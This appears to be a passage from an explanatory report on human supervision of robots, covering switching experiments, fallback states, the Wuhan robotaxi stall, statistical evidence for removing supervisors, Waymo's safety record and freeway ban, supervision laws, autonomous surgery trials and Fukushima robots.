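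More false alarms are acceptable when failures do more harm. Suppose 5% of attempts fail and the detector catches 90% of them. If catching a failure prevents as much harm as a false alarm causes, the detector is worth using as long as it raises false alarms on fewer than 4.7% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If catching a failure prevents ten times as much harm, perhaps because a failure could damage the robot, the limit rises to 47%. A company should therefore set the alarm threshold separately for each task, even if it uses the same robot and detector.

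Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not test calling a person for help. A person might save attempts that a script cannot, but might also respond too late.

### Switching by the person, the robot or both

In the systems described so far, the software decides when to involve a person. In others, the operator decides, or either the operator or the software can. Researchers at Birmingham, later with a colleague at Oxford, compared these arrangements using robots for disaster response.

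In the first experiment, reported in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 23 people guided a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings, so it navigated badly on its own. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving.

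Each person tried driving the robot, letting it drive to points they chose on a map, and switching between the two with a button. The score was the time in seconds plus ten for each collision, so lower was better:

| Mode | Average score | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 454 | 2.4 |
| Autonomy only | 490 | 0.6 |
| Switching by the person | 419 | 0.6 |

People could let the robot drive while they were distracted and take over when its laser readings became unreliable. The setup favoured switching control because the two problems never occurred together. If smoke had made the laser unreliable while the operator was busy, neither the robot nor the operator could have taken over from the other.

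In their later experiments, Chiou and colleagues added software that could switch modes when progress was too slow. Sixteen of the same people returned to the simulated maze. Twelve people, most of whom had taken part before, drove a real robot around offices looking for toy "victims" and hazard signs. The table shows the average time to finish. A dash means the team did not test that arrangement in the experiment.

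| Who could switch modes | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation only) | – | 366 s |
| The person | 419 s | 328 s |
| The software | 392 s | – |
| Either | 374 s | 350 s |

In simulation, people finished fastest when either they or the software could switch control. Practice may explain part of this, because the times for trials where only the person could switch came from the same people's first visit, seven months earlier. The software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average trial when either could switch. But people also completed the picture task faster than before, and some said they could ignore the robot because they trusted the software to keep it moving.

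With the real robot, the ranking reversed. Trials were significantly faster when only the person could switch than with teleoperation, but when either the person or the software could switch, trial times did not differ significantly from the other two conditions. The number of switches rose from 9 to 15 per trial when the software could also switch.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the extra switches to a conflict over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly around a box that was not on the map. The software measured only progress towards the original goal, which had slowed, so it switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back to finish the manoeuvre. The team had anticipated one such case and programmed the software not to take over while the robot was reversing, but it could not list every good reason for going slowly.

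Designers have trouble anticipating an operator's intentions, just as they do events in the environment. Chiou and colleagues suggest software that predicts what the operator is trying to do, explains why it proposes a switch in control, and lets the operator negotiate with it. For example, the operator could refuse a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre, while the software could insist on one in a critical situation.

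Until such software is reliable, it seems sensible to let an attentive operator decide and to use automatic switching only when the operator cannot, for example because the robot has lost its radio link or the operator has been called away or fallen ill.

### Why stopping is not always safe

If the robot cannot continue and nobody takes over, it needs a fallback state. Road-vehicle standards call this a minimal risk condition. Stopping is the obvious choice, but its safety depends on the robot and on where it is:

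| Robot | What happens if it stops | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary rover | It usually stays safe but loses driving time | Wait for instructions |
| Drone | It can hover only until its battery runs low, and it falls if its motors stop | Fly to a landing site chosen in advance, or land nearby |
| Arm holding a load | It may drop the load if it loses power, or keep pressing on someone it has trapped | Hold the load with brakes and lower it onto a support, or back away from the person |
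| Robotaxi | It may block traffic, and other vehicles may hit it | Pull over to the roadside |

The safer fallbacks need more of the robot's systems to keep working. A drone has to determine its position to reach a landing site, and a car has to sense the next lane before crossing it.

Designers need several fallbacks in order of preference, each relying on fewer working parts than the last. A car might drive to a side street if only its passenger screen fails, pull over if it loses one sensor, and brake in its lane only if it can no longer steer safely.

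A fixed recovery routine can also go wrong. The script in the RESCUE simulations made the arm freeze, lower and release anything it was holding, and then back away. It followed these steps without checking the scene, which may be one reason it helped in some conditions and did harm in others. A robot that doesn't check could release a cup above a person, rather than above a table, where this is usually safe.

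### The Wuhan stall

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said the failure had affected at least 100 cars. TechNode (2026) reports that the first cars stopped at 20:57, and that some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

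Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. Passengers could open the doors, but some stayed inside because of the heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers were stranded for nearly two hours.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated ring road. He called customer service repeatedly but got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, which suggests it had still been able to drive.

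One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Another passenger told reporters that the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

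Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. This is plausible because so many cars stopped at once. But police said only that there had been a system failure. Baidu had still not published the cause when FintecDaily reported in September that service had resumed in outer districts.

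If Zhu is right, the cars' fallback was designed for a problem with a single car, not a whole fleet. One robotaxi stopped in its lane is a nuisance that staff can reach quickly, but a hundred stopping at once block the roads staff would use. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had to wait because too many requests reached its staff at once, but in Wuhan the requests may not have reached anyone.

Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, similarly requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

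### What a good handover needs

Before relying on a person to take over, designers should check how long the whole handover takes. The request has to reach someone who is free, and that person has to understand the scene and respond. If this takes 20 seconds, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s has to ask for help 30 m before it reaches the problem. A car at 15 m/s would have to ask from 300 m away, where its sensors may not yet detect the problem. In most cases, the car therefore has to reach a safe place first and ask from there. The calculation should use the slowest responses the company expects.

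The person also needs to know why the robot is asking. In the Birmingham and Oxford experiments, operators learned which mode the software had chosen from an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice, but they weren't told why. KnowNo gives the person more information by showing the actions the robot is choosing between.

A robot's explanation of a failure can also mislead the operator. MIND's software writes a short note about each failure it detects, but it identified the problem correctly in only three of the eight stove failures that the team could check. Until such notes improve, the operator should treat them as guesses and also see the camera images and the robot's recent movements.

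Finally, the robot needs a time limit for getting an answer and a safe state to enter if none comes in time. If help is supposed to reach a car within five minutes, for example, someone also has to decide in advance what the car should do if help takes longer. Engineers can test this in simulation by cutting the connection and leaving the request unanswered, first with one robot and then with the whole fleet. The simulation should include the places where stopping would be most dangerous.

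## When to remove the supervisor, and when to bring one back

A robot that reaches a safe state when nobody answers its requests may be ready for less supervision. A company can take the safety driver out of a car, stop watching it continuously from a distance, or stop keeping anyone on call. Waymo has taken the first two steps but not the third. Each step removes a chance to catch errors, so the company needs evidence that the robot makes few enough errors.

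### How much failure-free work is enough

Suppose a robot has a probability p of failing in any hour, and that the hours are independent. The chance that it works for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

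p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a robot has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3 per 1,000 hours. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year could still fail about six times a year. That may be acceptable if a failure leaves a lawnmower stuck in a hedge, but not if it crushes someone's hand.

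Companies need far more evidence for rare events. To show that an event happens less than once per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of deaths on US roads, a company needs to drive about 300 million miles without one. If the event happens once during the test, the company needs 474 million miles. At four million miles a week, the 300 million miles would take almost a year and a half.

A robot also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot with a true rate of exactly one event per 100 million miles has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without one. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 74%.

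The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same during the test, but a company may update its software many times in a year and a half. If each version lasted a month, it would drive only about 17 million miles. A month without an event would show only that the rate was below about 17 events per 100 million miles. Discarding all the earlier evidence after each update would be too strict, since most updates change little, but counting all of it would be too generous if the update affected how the car brakes.

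Supervised hours can also make a robot look safer than it would be alone. If a safety driver grabbed the wheel five times in 1,000 hours and there were no crashes, that is partly because of the driver. Engineers can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what the robot would have done alone, and should count the intervention as a failure if they cannot tell.

### Easy hours and hard hours

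Suppose a delivery robot worked those 1,000 hours without failing, but only 50 of them were in snow. For snow, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/50 failures per hour, or about one every 17 hours. At that rate, the robot would fail nearly ten times in a winter month with 160 hours in snow, which is still consistent with its record.

The same problem affects rare events on an ordinary route, because even a very large mileage can contain little evidence about them. A car may drive a million miles on motorways and meet very few closed lanes. If a company wants to show that its cars enter fewer than 1% of the closed lanes they meet, it should count closures instead of miles, and it needs about 300 in a row without an error. Suppose, to use invented figures, that cars meet one closure every 10,000 motorway miles and do only a tenth of their driving on motorways. The company would then need three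 million motorway miles, or 30 million miles in total.

Companies can test cars on hard events without waiting for them to occur by chance. They can build a mock road closure on a test track, send cars with safety drivers to real closures, or simulate thousands of variations. Simulation is the cheapest, but it tests only the variations engineers thought of.

### Staged release

Staged release limits the harm a robot can do while its owner collects this evidence. The owner expands the robot's operating domain gradually and removes supervision separately for each part of it:

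1. A trained person sits in the robot or stands beside it, ready to stop it, while it works in the easiest conditions.
2. After enough failure-free encounters, the person stops watching and goes on call, but only for those conditions.
3. The owner adds one harder condition, such as night or rain, and brings the supervisor back for it.
4. The owner adds more robots only after a small group has coped with all the conditions on the list.

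The owner should decide before each stage how many encounters it requires and what failure rate is acceptable. Otherwise the owner may be tempted to end the stage as soon as the record looks good.

Failures take longer to find in a small group of cars, but fewer occur. Suppose a software update introduces an error that occurs once every 1,000 days that a car drives. The error will appear about once every 25 days if 40 cars receive the update, and about four times a day if 4,000 do.

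Some failures occur only in large fleets. Ten robotaxis with a remote staff of two would probably have managed the San Francisco power cut without a backlog, so a successful pilot with ten cars would not have revealed the problem.

Waymo has released its cars in stages by city and type of road. By November 2026, it had introduced freeway (motorway) driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its record on city streets and its trouble on freeways make it the best available test of whether robots need close supervision in unpredictable places.

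### Waymo's record on city streets

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's main result, which is that its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo publishes the rates behind this figure, in crashes per million miles:

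| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, compared with about 180 for Waymo. The reduction varied from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at junctions, where it had 15 crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, perhaps because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

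Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage from the same counties. It then adjusts these in two ways:

- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes.
- It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

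The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for little of the reduction. Without it, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%. The airbag comparison has no such allowance and shows the same 82% reduction as the injury comparison.

The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, combines many versions of the software, and covers no city with much snow. Its human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the result does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver. It cannot yet measure deaths separately. Even if none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average.

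### Independent analysis and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, did its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis.

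IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and left. Only 64 driverless Waymo crashes met their standard, so the results for individual cities are uncertain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

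This reduction in San Francisco is much smaller than the 90% in Waymo's own analysis. Both figures may be correct, because they cover different years and kinds of crash. Anyone quoting a single percentage should state which crashes it covers.

IIHS criticized the data more than the cars. US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

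Empty cars could also make Waymo look safer, because a crash is less likely to injure someone when the car has nobody in it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and an airbag deploys whether or not the car has a passenger.

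Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the cars and their software keep changing, so data from past miles may not reflect how the current system performs. He also objected to the word "autonomous", because remote staff help the cars when they have problems.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a car can drive in busy cities without anyone watching it continuously, and cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. But the cars had people on call, so the record is not evidence that the company could remove those people.

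City streets are unpredictable in the everyday sense, because children run out and drivers ignore red lights. But Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they encounter events like these regularly, and its engineers can list and test for them. That list is now so long that the remaining surprises on ordinary streets are rare or mild enough for the cars to do better than people.

### The freeway order

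On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

The DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day in San Francisco, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

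Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars handle closures. Its cars entered freeway construction zones in May, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some drove past signs closing the ramp. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide and told regulators in June about more than a dozen such cases. It updated its software and began restoring the rides in late July. Recall documents list eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

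Waymo said the incidents involved no injuries or collisions. After the order, it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its cars over closed freeway lanes. By the end of the month, its only fix was to keep them off freeways. It filed a second recall the same day over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one car followed an officer's directions but then crashed after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed an update for the hand-direction problem on 6 November.

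To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that some passengers could have longer journeys in the meantime.

### How both records can be true

Waymo's crash figures and the DMV's order are compatible because they cover different roads, periods and events. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on city streets because the cars have driven too few freeway miles. Its figures end in June, before the autumn incidents. They also count only crashes, so they leave out a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone.

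If one of the autumn incidents in a closure had killed a worker and Waymo had included it, injury crashes would have risen from about 180 to 181, and the reduction would still have been 82%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore be excellent even when the cars handle one uncommon situation badly.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. With no injuries in eleven incidents, the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate is about 24%, so nearly one in four might injure someone. The limit could be even higher because several cars may have entered the same closure, in which case the incidents were not independent.

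The order also has a weakness, because neither the DMV nor Waymo has published a comparison of how often human drivers and Waymo's cars enter closed lanes. Human drivers do so too, sometimes with fatal results. But workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and the incidents had continued after a pause, a recall and a software update, so it was reasonable for the regulator to ask for evidence before risking more incidents.

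The regulator stopped driverless cars from using freeways but let them keep running on city streets, even though freeways seem more predictable because they usually have no pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic. The two records therefore do not fit a simple rule that robots can work alone in predictable places and need people elsewhere.

Engineers have also known about road closures for as long as they have built self-driving cars, and Waymo knew after May that its own cars mishandled them, but its software still did not respond correctly. Listing possible events is therefore only a first step. The company also needs enough successful encounters with each dangerous event on the list.

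Remote staff would have been a poor substitute for better software here. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it, and even a person watching the video would have only seconds to act. A specialist behind the wheel is the right kind of supervision for the tests because they can see the cones directly and brake at once.

### What the law requires

Laws differ in whether they limit where a robot may work alone, how many people must supervise it, or both.

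The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as driverless forklifts and construction vehicles, but not ordinary cars. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information remotely. That person may only start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must also warn the person about unforeseen or dangerous situations, and it must not be able to operate when the function is off.

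Nobody has to watch the machine all the time, since the regulation defines the function as non-permanent monitoring. The regulation also lets manufacturers either have the machine work inside a protected enclosure or equip it with devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles.

Germany's road traffic act has allowed driverless vehicles since 2021, but only in operating areas the authorities have approved. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who doesn't have to watch continuously. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must put itself into a safe state, a situation that apparently caused trouble in Wuhan. A separate ordinance has allowed people to drive vehicles remotely in approved areas since December 2025, as a five-year trial.

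Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further, counting a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The authorities approve a vehicle for particular places and circumstances. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The government aims to put the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

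California approves driverless cars for a stated operating domain and can restrict a permit if the cars prove unsafe in part of that domain, as it did with freeways. Its rules distinguish a remote driver, who controls the vehicle's movement and needs a suitable driving licence, from a remote assistant, who only gives information or advice.

China's 2023 trial guidelines from the transport ministry require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis in designated areas. In 2026, after the Wuhan stall, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles. A suspension like this limits fleet growth whatever the environment, but it doesn't put a supervisor into cars that already have permits.

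| Rules | Do they depend on the environment? | Do they require a person everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| EU machinery regulation | Partly: an enclosure or detection devices | Yes, where the supervisory function is relevant, but not continuously |
| Germany | Yes: approved operating areas | Yes, a technical supervisor, but not continuously |
| Britain | Yes: approved places and circumstances | A responsible person in the vehicle or a licensed operator |
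| California | Yes: a stated operating domain | Remote staff must be able to communicate with the car, but need not drive it |
| China's taxi guidelines | Yes: designated areas | Yes, at least one remote officer for every three cars |

The evidence seems to support an approved environment with a person on call better than a fixed ratio of staff to cars. Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote agent on duty, so China's ratio would require about 14 times as many staff. More staff would have helped in the San Francisco power cut, but they would not have stopped a car from entering a road closure without contacting an agent. The main advantage of a ratio may be that an inspector can easily check it.

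### Signs that supervision should return

A company that removes a supervisor should decide at the same time what would bring the supervisor back. Four signs deserve particular attention.

Earlier evidence about a robot's performance becomes less relevant when the site changes, for example when new trades arrive on a building site. A planned change is easy to prepare for because the manager knows the date. Unplanned changes need a trigger for bringing the supervisor back, such as a mismatch between the robot's map and what its sensors detect.

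A software update can introduce new errors or fail to remove an old one. Suppose a fleet enters one closure a week and the company installs a fix. Three weeks without an incident would show only that the rate is below about one a week, which is not evidence of improvement. To show that the rate has fallen to less than a tenth of what it was, the company needs 30 weeks without an incident at the same level of exposure, or the equivalent number of closures on a test track. Most of Waymo's school bus violations came after an update, which is another reason not to treat a fix as proof that the problem is solved.

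Rising requests for help can reveal a problem before it causes harm. If a fleet normally makes 20 unrelated requests a day, chance would produce 35 or more on fewer than one day in 500, so a manager who sees 35 should look for a cause. Requests per mile are more useful than the total, which also rises when the fleet grows. A sudden fall deserves attention too, because an update may have made the robots more confident without making them more accurate. Regulators and passengers cannot easily watch for these changes, since all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned kept their intervention rates secret.

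A single failure of a new kind can justify bringing people back if the next one could kill someone. A robotaxi that tries to pass a police roadblock is much stronger evidence about the rest of its fleet than a human driver who does so is about other drivers, because the cars run nearly the same software. Engineers should search the records of all the cars for similar cases that ended well by luck.

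A company can bring the supervisor back in only some of its cars. If the failures occur only in freeway closures, it can put specialists in its freeway cars and leave the others unchanged. If it doesn't know what the failures have in common, it has to restrict the cars more widely until it does. Stopping the service may be safer than restoring remote supervision, especially at speeds where a remote person could not react in time.

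Staff also have to be available when there are signs that supervision is needed again. A company that has dismissed its safety drivers cannot bring them back the next day, and those who return may have lost some of their skill. Keeping a small group in practice on test routes costs money even when nothing is wrong, but it lets the company restore supervision within hours instead of weeks.

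## Surgery, nuclear sites and homes: three decisions worked through

A surgeon is nearly always in the room during a robotic operation and could take over from the robot within seconds, yet surgeons still control almost every movement that most surgical robots make. By contrast, nobody can stand beside a robot inside a wrecked nuclear reactor, and the people beside a household robot usually don't know how to operate it.

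If we consider each part of the work separately, a person doesn't need to control all of it, even though surgery, nuclear sites and homes are all hard to predict.

### Why surgeons still move the instruments

*Surgery 4.0* puts most robotic surgery at level 1 on a six-level scale of surgical autonomy, because the surgeon controls the whole operation through the robot. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. The two reviews number the levels differently, but both describe the surgeon as performing the operation.

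*Surgery 4.0* also lists exceptions. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, then the lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In some bone operations, the surgeon approves a plan and matches it to the patient's anatomy, then a robot mills the cavity for the implant. The surgeon supervises in both cases but doesn't guide the tool by hand.

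*Surgery 4.0* rates these machines at level 4. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* reserves that level for robots that generate and select the surgical plan themselves, so a laser that applies a surgeon's settings might not qualify.

These lasers work autonomously even though an error could blind a patient, so the risk of serious harm does not rule out autonomy. The surgeon makes the task predictable before the machine starts. An eye held in place can hardly move and bone keeps its shape, so the plan is still correct when the machine carries it out. Soft organs stretch, slide and move with each breath, so a plan based on an earlier scan may be wrong by the time the instrument arrives.

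### The gallbladder experiment

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of autonomy on soft tissue, done at Johns Hopkins University. A robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body. It succeeded on all eight, none of which it had seen in training, and no surgeon had to intervene.

The robot did the middle part of the operation. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot placed three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut between the clips. It did not free the gallbladder from the liver beforehand or remove it afterwards.

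*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system that divides the work between two learned models. Every three seconds, the first uses recent camera images to select one of 17 steps and assess whether the robot needs to correct itself. It then produces an instruction in words, such as telling the robot to move its right arm to the right. The second model turns this instruction into about two seconds of movement.

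The team trained the models on about 17 hours of recorded operations on 34 other organs. It also put the robot into bad positions on purpose and recorded how a person corrected them. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the trained robot recovering from its own errors. In one case, it was about to clip both tubes together but corrected itself to clip only one. In others, it missed the tube or failed to grasp the gallbladder, then tried again.

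The first model chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot probably succeeded anyway because it looked again three seconds later, and a slightly misplaced gripper does no harm until it closes, but a robot that cut in the wrong place could not try again.

People still loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but was about 41% slower. Krieger said the team had run it slowly so that people could intervene.

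Eight successes are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 31%. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 900 operations without a serious injury to show that a robot seriously injures fewer than 1 in 300 patients.

### What live, bleeding tissue adds

Operating on an organ on a bench avoids the difficulties of bleeding and movement from breathing. Later experiments have added some of these difficulties, usually with a person doing more of the work.

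In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026), Fan, Eagleson and colleagues pumped artificial blood through pig spleens and cut them. Their robot found the wound, sucked away the blood and moved a hot hook across the wound's surface to seal it. A supervisor first confirmed that the robot had located the wound correctly, and a person switched on the current with a pedal.

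The robot treated 82.9% of the wound surface on average. It covered at least 97% in four of the seven wounds but less than 70% in the other three. These percentages measure how much of the surface the hook burned, not whether the bleeding stopped.

Blood and smoke caused most of the sensing problems. A pool of blood has little visible texture, so the software sometimes detected contact while the tool was still above the surface. Smoke hid the hook, so the robot followed a path calculated in advance instead of steering by camera. It had no three-dimensional model of the wound, and the hook got stuck in one of the deeper cuts.

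The operator also made errors. In one wound, the hook scarred the tissue as it left, partly because the operator mistimed the pedal press. Keeping a dangerous action under human control is sensible, but it requires the operator's timing to match the robot's.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned policy on live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. In three of four rabbits, the policy then grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off with an electrically heated tool, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand.

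During these runs, the surgeon mainly pressed a key when it was time for the next stage. The team's software for recognising the stage from the camera picture agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, the policy completed its approach in 81% of runs when given the correct stage, and in 25% when similar software supplied the stage.

The building robot also did best when a person made the decisions and left the precise movements to the software. In the rabbits, the policy was gentle as well as precise. Each instrument should pivot at the small port where it enters, without pulling on the body wall. The pivot error never exceeded 0.84 mm under the policy, and it passed the 5 mm safety limit only while people were controlling the robot, although they may have been making harder movements at the time. But three successful runs on one day are a very small sample, and the rabbits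 had healthy appendixes.

A third experiment shows what a person adds when something goes wrong. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgeon teleoperating a humanoid robot to remove gallbladders from two live pigs. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept moving the entry points. The team had to set up, recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second.

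In the second pig, bile leaked and the liver bled. The surgeon recognised the new problems, changed the order of work and switched to suction and heat to deal with them. A policy trained only to clip and cut would probably have had no useful response.

### What the surgeon's presence is worth

Because the surgeon still has to be there, autonomy saves a hospital little money unless it makes operations faster or better. Even at level 4, as *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* defines it, the surgeon has to approve the plan and supervise. Krieger argues that a surgeon tired late in the day could watch the robot do some portions and intervene if necessary. But a tired surgeon may also supervise poorly, because people's attention fades quickly when little happens, and a wrong cut takes less than a second.

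Autonomy is more attractive where a robot could do something surgeons find difficult. Krieger's example is cutting out a tumour whose edges are visible on a scan but not to the eye. That work is at an early stage. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a complete tumour mass. None dealt with imaging during the operation while the tissue was deforming and partly hidden.

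For now, the evidence seems to best support giving the robot the parts of an operation that are easy to check or reverse. Krieger told Science Friday that US regulators had recently approved a camera that follows the operation by itself, and he expected suction and holding tissue to come next. If the camera drifts, the surgeon briefly loses the view and can move the camera back. Clipping and cutting need much larger trials in live animals before robots take them over, and the surgeon should still handle unexpected bleeding.

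### Fukushima: slow work where nobody can go

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, operators drove robots through the damaged buildings by remote control, even when the robots had some autonomous functions. Their caution was reasonable because rubble lay where the plans showed clear floors, and a robot that got stuck could block the route for the next one. Radiation can also degrade cameras and electronics during a job. The operators usually had time to decide what to do, because a slow robot can stand still while it waits for a command.

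The hardest task is removing the melted fuel and other debris. About 880 tonnes of hazardous material remain, according to AFP's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026). The plant's owner, TEPCO, has so far retrieved two tiny samples from the Unit 2 reactor, on 7 November 2024 and 22 April 2025. The second weighed about 0.187 g, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* from Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

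Both retrievals used a telescopic arm that workers controlled remotely. The American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024) reports that problems with the arm led TEPCO to suspend the first attempt soon after it began in August. TEPCO resumed in September, stopped again because of problems with the arm's cameras, and restarted in late October.

One problem was that workers had arranged the pipes that push the arm forward in the wrong order. The Independent reports that before the second retrieval, workers trained intensively to check the pipes and TEPCO fitted a new camera. Better autonomy would not have prevented the mistake with the pipes, and a robot steering itself by camera would also have had to stop when the cameras failed.

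The next attempt is meant to use a much larger arm. IRID (2026), the research body that developed it, reports that the arm is 22 m long, has 18 joints and weighs 4.6 tonnes. Development began in 2017, and the arm reached the plant in April 2026. An operator could hardly steer 18 joints one by one through a narrow opening, so in arms of this kind a person usually directs the tip while software calculates how the joints should move.

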